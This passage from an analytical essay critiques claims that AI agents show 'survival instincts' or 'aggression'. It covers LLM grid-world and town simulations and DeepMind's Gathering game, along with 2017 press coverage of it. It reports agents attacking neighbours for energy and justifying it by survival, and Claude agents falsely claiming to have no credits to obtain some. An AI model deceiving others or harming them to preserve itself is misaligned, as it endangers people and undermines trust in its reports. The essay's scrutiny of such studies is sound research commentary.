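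The two attacks that Masumori and Ikegami quote don't look much like the result of this calculation. In one, the agent considers attacking because its neighbour hasn't answered an earlier message, then announces, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Waiting for an answer reduced the energy the agent could take. The delay fits a story about a reluctant killer, but an agent that hoped for help with the search would also have asked first.

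### How much six trials can show

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and prompt. The sharing averages also fit this. For Claude Sonnet 4, Masumori and Ikegami report a mean of 0.333 shares per trial with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is what six trials would give if one had two shares and the others had none. If so, GPT-4o's 83.3% is five trials out of six, and its 16.7% is one.

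The game sentence may well have made a difference, but there were too few trials to establish that it did. If it had no effect, and six of GPT-4o's twelve trials would have included an attack under either prompt, chance alone would still produce a split at least as uneven as five to one about 8% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from three attacks to none, the figure is about 18%.

Differences between models are better supported. A gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 under the default prompt would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time, and four other models never attacked either. But a model that attacks in 30% of trials would make no attacks in six trials about 12% of the time, so a count of zero doesn't mean that a model would never attack.

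The attack rate can also be high per trial but low per decision. If both agents stand still, they make about 40 decisions in total per trial. With a 4.4% chance of attacking at each decision, about 83% of trials would include at least one attack. GPT-4o may therefore have passed up many opportunities before it attacked.

### Attacks and the fear of death

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts". In a second experiment that bears on this claim, they instructed an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version and crossed poison in the other, where the prompt included a warning that stepping on the poison would soon kill the agent.

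If attacking a neighbour and avoiding poison both came from a drive to survive, we would expect the same models to do both:

| Model | Attacked a neighbour (default prompt) | Followed the instruction despite the poison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 33.3% each |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% each |

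Only GPT-4o did both often. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked for energy in half of its trials but walked into the poison every time. Three models usually avoided the poison but never attacked. (GPT-4o-mini followed the instruction only half the time even on the safe path, so its result means less.)

Models could still have a survival instinct that something else sometimes overrides, such as obedience in Gemini 2.5 Pro or reluctance to harm others in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But these other influences would then determine most of the behaviour, and knowing that a model had the instinct would barely help us predict whether it attacks.

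Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4o attacked while GPT-4o-mini didn't, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and the two Gemini models attacked equally often under the default prompt.

"Survival" is also a loose term in these experiments. When an agent dies, the program removes it from the grid, but the same model can play again in the next trial. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents stop operating once they have used up a budget of generated text, and a footnote calls "survival" an analogy.

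### Imitation and the effect of wording

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing. They argue that people's accounts of decisions and competition are full of reasoning about survival, and that models absorb these patterns when they learn to predict text. This explanation is plausible and doesn't require the model to want to stay alive. A prompt about a creature that is low on energy and able to kill its neighbour resembles a familiar story, and asking for feelings encourages the model to write as a character in it.

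The researchers checked whether the word "kill" was responsible for the attacks. In preliminary trials, they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and the models behaved similarly. However, the prompt still presented attacking as a way to get energy, and the form still had a line for an attack at every step.

The agents' statements about their own motives are also weak evidence. The form puts the thoughts before the move, so they may influence it, but the model produces both by continuing the text. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation that tells agents how much energy and lifetime they have left, one agent announces that it is "taking energy in self-defense" after another agent's attempt. The model may have assessed a threat, or it may have supplied the excuse people usually give in such a situation.

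Masumori and Ikegami take the effect of the game sentence on GPT-4o as evidence for the instinct. They suggest that its attacks reflected a real concern for survival rather than strategic play, presumably reasoning that a game puts no real life at risk. Imitation could also explain the effect, since a different description calls up different kinds of text. But killing is ordinary in many games, so someone who believed in imitation could just as easily have expected more attacks.

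Prompt wording affects how models play other games too. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested them in two economic games, one about sharing network capacity and one about firms competing in a market. When prompts covered several rounds and one player's gain need not be another's loss, the agents tended to cooperate instead of settling on the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Most models could play the best response for a given payoff when instructed to. GPT-4.1's failure to attack may therefore reflect how it approached the situation rather than an inability to recognize that killing would extend its life.

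A model inclined to cooperate may also fail to recognize when an attack would help everyone. Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents into a version of Harvest with bots that eat apples faster than they grow back. The group would do best if the agents left the last apple on each tree and fired at players that overharvested. The agents were inclined to cooperate but didn't show a clear understanding of how to do so effectively. A low attack rate can therefore come from poor play as well as from restraint.

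### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all eight that Masumori and Ikegami tested, and nobody seems to have repeated the two-agent trial with models from 2026. *You Only Align Once* (2026) also uses a language-model version of Sugarscape, but it studies whether agents keep their side of a trade. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in an open world rather than a closed one that researchers design.

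The closest experiment with newer models is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten agents in a simulated town for up to 15 days. Each of four models had a separate world, and a fifth world had a mixture of models. Agents constantly lose energy, and recharging costs credits. They can steal up to 10 credits at a time. They can also punch each other, which the prompt lists as one way to restore a need called "Influence". The prompt also describes theft as illegal and violence as criminal.

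Akkil and colleagues count successful punches, thefts and arson attacks as crimes. They ran each version several times and found similar overall patterns, but report figures from one run of each. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a summary by the company behind the study, gives these totals for the four single-model worlds:

| Model | Crimes | What happened to the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | all survived |
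| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | all survived |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | all died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | all died within seven days |

Punches can't kill, so this doesn't test whether agents would kill for energy. Agents die only when their energy runs out or the others vote to remove them. But as in the two-agent trial, the models behaved very differently under the same rules. The Grok and Gemini worlds each had roughly 46 crimes per day, so Gemini's much higher total comes from its agents living longer.

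Crime was neither necessary nor sufficient for survival in this town. The agents running Claude all survived without committing any crimes, while those running Grok died despite committing 183. In Akkil and colleagues' excerpt from the Grok world, one agent punches another, who punches back within the same minute. Thefts and threats follow over about an hour. This looks more like a feud than a search for energy, though some of the roles in the prompt encouraged conflict. The "conflict mediator", for example, was supposed to force disagreements into the open, including through physical confrontations.

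### Safety training and its limits

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to avoid causing harm. This could explain why the Claude models in both experiments did not harm others, even when killing or stealing would have gained them energy or credits. They still tried to gain credits by deception, however. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world, more than in any other, in which an agent asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

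Another Claude model was far more violent in a different game. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a 9 by 9 grid where each had to consume some food every turn to stay alive. The agents made 76 and 85 attacks in the two games that required the least food, and 19 in the game that required the most. Much of this drop came from agents dying sooner. Attacks made up 12% or 13% of all actions when the food requirement was lowest and 9% when it was highest, so making survival harder didn't make the agents more likely to attack.

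In another game, where agents competed to reproduce and could survive easily, none attacked. Pasichnyk suggests the agents avoided harming potential mates. But the map, the available actions and the agents' roles also changed, and most of Pasichnyk's results come from single games.

Several differences could explain the contrast with Masumori and Ikegami's Claude models. The model versions differ, and in Pasichnyk's game an attack causes damage instead of killing outright. The agents also have scores for strength, endurance and charisma, as in a fantasy role-playing game, which may make combat seem like an ordinary move. If safety training restrains these models, its effect seems to depend on how the game presents violence.

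A developer's general approach to safety can't explain all the differences either, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI but behaved very differently. None of these experiments compared the same model before and after safety training, which researchers would need to do to measure its effect.

Behaviour also depends on the neighbours. In the mixed town, an agent called Kade ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that had committed no crimes in its own world. Another agent, Flora, burned Kade's home twice. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice, its only three violations in 4,122 actions. Akkil and colleagues see this as an agent drifting towards the norms of those around it. Simple retaliation would explain it just as well, because nobody had burned down a home in the Claude world. (The paper and the company's summary disagree about the total number of crimes in the mixed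 world, giving 237 and 352.)

### Separating the explanations

Language models are easier to test for a disposition to attack than the trained fighters discussed earlier, because the models' weights stay fixed in every trial and researchers can explain a new rule to them in one sentence.

Each of these changes to the two-agent trial would help to separate the explanations:

| Change to the prompt | If the model reasons about survival | If it imitates survival stories | If safety training holds it back |
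|---|---|---|---|
| A kill brings no energy | attacks become rarer | attacks may continue | still no attacks |
| Both agents will receive plenty of food on the next step | attacks stop | attacks become rarer if the scene no longer seems desperate | still no attacks |
| Neutral wording describes the same effect of an attack | no change | attacks become rarer | attacks may begin |
| No request for thoughts and feelings | little change if it can still work out the payoffs | attacks become rarer | little change |

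A further test would separate taking energy from removing a rival, since an agent in Masumori and Ikegami's world does both when it kills its neighbour. The simulation in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) already has separate actions for these. "Fight" damages another agent, "rob" takes some of its energy, and each uses 1 unit of the attacker's energy. An agent that only needs energy should rob. If it chose to fight when the victim was no threat and there was no food to compete for, a need for energy wouldn't explain the attack.

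Researchers would also need more than six trials for each version. A model that attacks in 10% of trials has about a 53% chance of completing six without attacking, but only about a 4% chance of completing thirty.

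## What the word "aggression" claims about a learned policy

Others had linked a model's size to aggression before Masumori and Ikegami did. In February 2017, news outlets reported that an AI from Google's DeepMind had become "highly aggressive" in stressful situations, and that the more intelligent versions attacked more. The reports were about Red and Blue, the agents in Gathering. Both claims were based on one measurement, how often the agents fired the beam.

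### From a firing rate to a headline

Leibo and colleagues measured how uncooperative a policy is by dividing the number of shots an agent fired by the time both players were on the map. They label the result "beam-use rate (aggressiveness)", and it counts both hits and misses. When they call some policies "highly aggressive", they mean that agents trained with scarce apples or long removals fired often.

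ScienceAlert's *Google Deep Mind has learned to become highly aggressive in stressful situations* uses the same phrase and adds stress. The only things in the experiment that correspond to stress are slow-growing apples and long removals. ScienceAlert has since revised the article, but Protothema's *Google's new AI has learned to become "Highly Aggressive" in stressful situations* (2017), a copy from 14 February, keeps the early wording.

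The experiment compared different networks, each trained at a single rate of apple regrowth. ScienceAlert instead described one pair of agents changing its behaviour during a game, saying that the agents turned on each other "as soon as the apples began to dwindle". This is an easy misreading of DeepMind's own summary, where Leibo and colleagues write that agents learn to tag "as the number of apples is reduced".

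Losing isn't defined in Gathering, since each agent's reward depends only on its own apples. An agent sees only an image of the squares around it, with no score. It couldn't have kept count itself, because the agents had no short-term memory, as Leibo told the journalist Jeremy Kahn in New Equipment Digest's *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017). This conflicts with ScienceAlert's report that the AI attacks when it "feels like it's about to lose", and with the similar account Burgess (2017) had already given in Wired, in *Google Deep Mind AI adapts to the environment it is in*.

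ScienceAlert reports that Leibo told Wired that "the greed motivation reflects the temptation to take out a rival". The sentence comes from the paper, which Burgess had credited in Wired. In the paper, greed is the inequality T > R. Readers who take the quotation for an interview remark and have never seen the payoff table will probably think Leibo is describing what the agents feel.

By 13 February, Martin (2017), in *Google's DeepMind becomes 'highly aggressive' when stressed warns search giant*, was presenting the finding as a warning from Google. Leibo and colleagues give no warning, and hope that such models will help people manage traffic and the economy. Martin and ScienceAlert both treat DeepMind, a company, as a single AI that had already mastered Go. The default agents in Gathering had two layers of 32 units, or about 34,000 adjustable numbers if every unit connects to every input.

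### Why larger networks fired more

The claim about intelligence rests on a comparison of two network sizes, in which agents with the larger network fired more at every level of scarcity. Leibo and colleagues write that the number of units "may be interpreted as their cognitive capacity". ScienceAlert called this intelligence and wrote that the "less intelligent" versions "opted" to share the apples.

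Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each behaviour is to learn. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival. To tag the rival, it has to line up a narrow beam with a moving target and hit it twice, which takes a larger network to learn.

A difference in skill alone could produce the gap. In the earlier example of a patient agent, trying to tag the rival was worthwhile only if the attempt succeeded more than about 23% of the time. Suppose a small network succeeds in 15% of its attempts and a large one in 50%. Training would then teach the large network to tag and the small one not to, even though both have the same reward and neither is more hostile than the other.

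The second game in the paper, Wolfpack, separates skill from hostility better. Two players, the wolves, chase a third, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Leibo and colleagues saw the wolves cooperate either by finding each other first and hunting together, or by one finding the prey and waiting for its partner.

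Suppose a wolf earns a reward of 1 for capturing prey alone and 3 for capturing it with a partner. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting k steps for the partner is worthwhile if 0.99^k × 3 > 1, which holds for up to 109 steps, provided the prey doesn't escape. But the wolf benefits from waiting only if it can tell when its partner is close enough. Hunting alone doesn't require this judgement, so cooperation is harder to learn here.

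In Wolfpack, the larger networks cooperated more. If larger networks were more aggressive by nature, we would expect them to hunt alone at least as often as smaller ones. The two results together are consistent with a simpler explanation, that larger networks are better at learning whatever difficult behaviour the game rewards. Leibo and colleagues found Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in both games, so we could not have predicted the reversal from a payoff table alone.

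The aiming explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result and report no hit rates. Researchers could test it by giving both networks a beam that aims automatically. If the small networks then fired as often as the large ones, aiming would explain the gap.

Some journalists got this right. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) explains the difficulty of aiming and reports the reversal in Wolfpack. Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful* does too, despite its headline and a remark about AI mimicking "human-like emotional responses". ScienceAlert credits its account of the smaller and larger networks to Gizmodo's *Google Test Of AI's Killer Instinct Shows We Should Be Very Careful*, which also reported that the larger network was quicker to cooperate in Wolfpack. ScienceAlert describes Wolfpack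 but omits that finding, which is the best evidence against its own story.

### Intent to harm

Psychologists have disagreed about whether aggression requires intent. Arnold Buss, in *The Psychology of Aggression* (1961), defined aggression as delivering noxious stimuli to another organism and left out intent because observers can't see it. Most later definitions include intent. Anderson and Bushman (2002), in *Human Aggression*, define human aggression as behaviour directed at another individual with the immediate intent to cause harm. The aggressor must also believe that the act will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. Under this definition, a dentist who causes pain is not aggressive, and neither is someone who hurts another person by accident.

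It is doubtful that agents in Gathering meet even Buss's definition of aggression, which seems the easiest for a game agent to meet. A tagged player receives no negative reward and only stops collecting apples for a while.

Buss also distinguished angry aggression from instrumental aggression, and Seymour Feshbach made a similar distinction in 1964 between hostile and instrumental aggression. In the traditional view, hostile aggression is an impulsive, angry reaction to provocation whose final aim is to hurt the victim, while instrumental aggression is a planned means to some other end, such as money.

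Bushman and Anderson argued in 2001 that psychologists should give up this dichotomy for people, because it confuses the reason for an act with the amount of thought behind it and doesn't account for acts with several motives. They accepted that it captures important features of aggression in other animals. They also distinguished immediate goals from ultimate ones. A robber and a brawler both intend harm as an immediate goal, but the robber ultimately wants money, while the brawler usually wants the harm itself.

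Gathering is an odd example of their complaint. Blue's shots may be a means to apples, which would make them instrumental, but Blue does not plan them. Its network chooses an action from the current image in a single pass, and Leibo and colleagues write that their model covers only behaviour that arises "by habit". The shots fit neither traditional type, because they are automatic yet may serve a further purpose.

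Going through the definitions part by part gives a mixed result for an agent like Blue:

| Part of a definition | Does it apply to Blue? |
|---|---|
| Directs the act at another individual | yes, if its shots follow Red's position |
| Intends harm as an immediate goal | doubtful, since it gains from Red's absence whether or not Red suffers |
| Believes the act will harm the target | no evidence, since its network estimates only its own future apples |
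| Believes the target wants to avoid the act | no evidence, though it may have learned that rivals dodge |
| Acts from anger at a provocation | no evidence of anger, and no memory of earlier hits |
| Has harm as its ultimate goal | possible, and it would amount to spite, but nobody has tested for it |
| Uses the act as a means to something else | yes, if the shots depend on the shortage of apples |

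The row on immediate intent is the hardest to settle. Suppose a tag sent Red to a second orchard with more apples than it could eat. Blue would gain as much from firing as before, but Red would be better off. An agent that intended harm would have a reason to stop once it had learned where Red goes, while one that intended only to remove Red from the first orchard would keep firing. By Anderson and Bushman's definition, the second agent's shots would not be aggression.

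Language models come closer to meeting the conditions about belief. The GPT-4o agent apologised to its neighbour before attacking, and an apology makes sense only if the attack is harmful and unwelcome. We would need the same changes to its prompt to tell whether the model believed this or was completing a familiar scene.

### Fighting and hunting

Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, have often called animals aggressive without requiring them to have any belief about harm, but many exclude hunting. In *On Aggression* (1963), Konrad Lorenz kept the term "aggression" for fighting between members of the same species. A lion that brings down a buffalo is after food, and Lorenz thought the buffalo provoked its aggression no more than a turkey in the larder provokes ours. The psychologist Kenneth Moyer, however, included predatory aggression in his 1968 list of kinds of aggression.

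Leibo and colleagues' use of "aggression" fits Lorenz's usage better than the psychologists' definition. Two agents of the same kind that drive each other away from food are doing what ethologists routinely call aggression in birds or fish. In this sense, the word describes a pattern of behaviour without specifying the mechanism behind it.

Other games are harder to classify. In Neural MMO, an attacker takes food and water from its victim with every hit, which looks like predation, but the victim is another agent of its own kind. The attack counts as aggression judged by who the victim is, but as something closer to hunting judged by what the attacker gets. An agent that attacks only for loot should stop attacking victims that carry nothing, while one that attacks to fend off competitors should still attack them.

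The Wolfpack results can be described as cooperation or aggression, depending on which player we treat as the potential victim. The prey is a player too, and larger networks were better at cornering it together. Leibo and colleagues score this as cooperation because they measure how the wolves treat each other. A reporter who counted attacks on the prey could have written, just as accurately, that larger networks became better killers in both games.

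### Names that assume the answer

The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized this kind of naming in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), calling such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who labels a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be shown. McDermott suggested calling the routine something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands.

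The same exercise works on Gathering. If we replace "aggressiveness" with "G0034", the main result becomes "G0034 rises when apples grow back slowly". This is accurate, and readers would ask what G0034 measures, not whether the agent was under stress. It measures the rate of beam use, but calling it "aggressiveness" suggests that we already know what is being measured.

Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, make the complaint more moderately. They are concerned about what they call rich psychological concepts, such as agency and theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to others), but not about "memory" or "learning". Animal researchers have argued for decades over what would count as evidence for these rich concepts, and AI researchers can borrow the words without adopting the standards that go with them.

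Shevlin and Halina's example of good practice is ToMnet, a network that learned to predict what other agents in a small grid world would do. It passed a traditional test of whether one agent can recognise another's false belief. Psychologists would still say that it reads behaviour rather than minds, but Shevlin and Halina think this makes the result more interesting, because it shows that reading behaviour is enough to pass the test. Similarly, an agent in Gathering that has learned where rivals dodge can aim well without any notion that its target wants to get away.

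Shevlin and Halina also point out that many of these words carry a moral judgement as well as a description. "Aggression" seems a clear case, though they don't discuss it, since calling someone aggressive is usually a criticism. They think researchers have a practical interest in avoiding words that the press and policymakers will take in the everyday sense, and the coverage of Gathering supports this. They don't, however, hold researchers responsible for sensational reporting.

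### The case for talking about goals

Plain mechanical language also has drawbacks. A full account of one of Blue's shots would list tens of thousands of multiplications without helping us predict what Blue will do in a different orchard. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended another way of explaining behaviour, which he called the intentional stance. Silicon Republic's *'We are programmed to see ourselves in AI'* summarises it as treating an object, human or not, as though it were a rational agent. His favourite example was a chess computer. Hardly anyone can predict its next move from its circuits, but a good player can often predict it by assuming that the computer wants to win and working out the best move.

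On this view, "Blue wants apples" is a legitimate description as long as it predicts Blue's behavior well. It predicts that Blue will fire more when apples are scarce and hold its fire when there are more than it can eat. "Blue wants Red gone" predicts that Blue will keep firing even when apples are plentiful. An experiment can decide between these descriptions, and neither requires a view about Blue's inner life. "Blue is aggressive" is less useful because it fits both.

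Dennett's standard also counts against dismissing the word too quickly. Responding to the headlines, Loukides (2017) argued in *Artificial intelligence* that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment, since an agent that is allowed to fire will fire when this helps it win. He added that a computer wouldn't shoot as a reflex, or because it was scared or having fun. He may be right about fear and fun, but a trained network could easily shoot as a reflex if it had learned to respond to the mere sight of a rival. Leibo and colleagues did not test for that, and their own comparison with habit learning makes it a real possibility.

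Defence in Depth's *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines* (2017) similarly contrasts the agents' "rational" decisions with human motives. Calling an agent "rational" sounds more sober than calling it "aggressive", but it is also a claim about how the policy behaves in untried situations, namely that the agent will stop attacking when attacks no longer benefit it.

Suppose the tests described earlier found an agent that kept attacking harmless rivals when food was plentiful, and gave up points to do it. It would be false to say that this agent was only maximising its reward. Someone who refused to speak of a disposition because the agent has no feelings would leave out the most useful fact about it, that it attacks even when doing so loses it points. Shevlin and Halina similarly argue that knowing how a machine arrives at an output doesn't settle whether a psychological concept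 applies, partly because scientists still disagree about what underlies many of these capacities in people.

A program can have a disposition to attack. The problem with the headlines is that the reporters knew only how often the program fired, but wrote as though they had found an aggressive temperament.

### Wording that fits the evidence

Most of the loose phrases have a replacement that is about as short and that a reader could check:

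| Loose wording | Wording that fits the evidence |
|---|---|
| The AI becomes aggressive under stress | Agents trained where apples grew back slowly fired more often |
| It attacks when it feels it is losing | Agents fired more often when a tagged rival stayed away longer |
| Smarter AI is more aggressive | Larger networks fired more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack |
| The agents were greedy | Tagging a peaceful rival earned more than leaving it alone |
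| It shoots only because shooting pays | Shooting paid during training, and nobody has tested these agents where it doesn't |
| GPT-4o has a killer instinct | GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials with one prompt and 16.7% with another |

A writer can call an agent "aggressive" if the article defines the word at first use, for instance as shots per step while both players are on the map, and keeps that meaning throughout. A stronger word such as "spiteful" needs stronger evidence. A reporter could use it without exaggerating if a frozen agent repeatedly gave up 1 point on the last step of a game to make its rival lose 5, but did not give up points for harmless shots.
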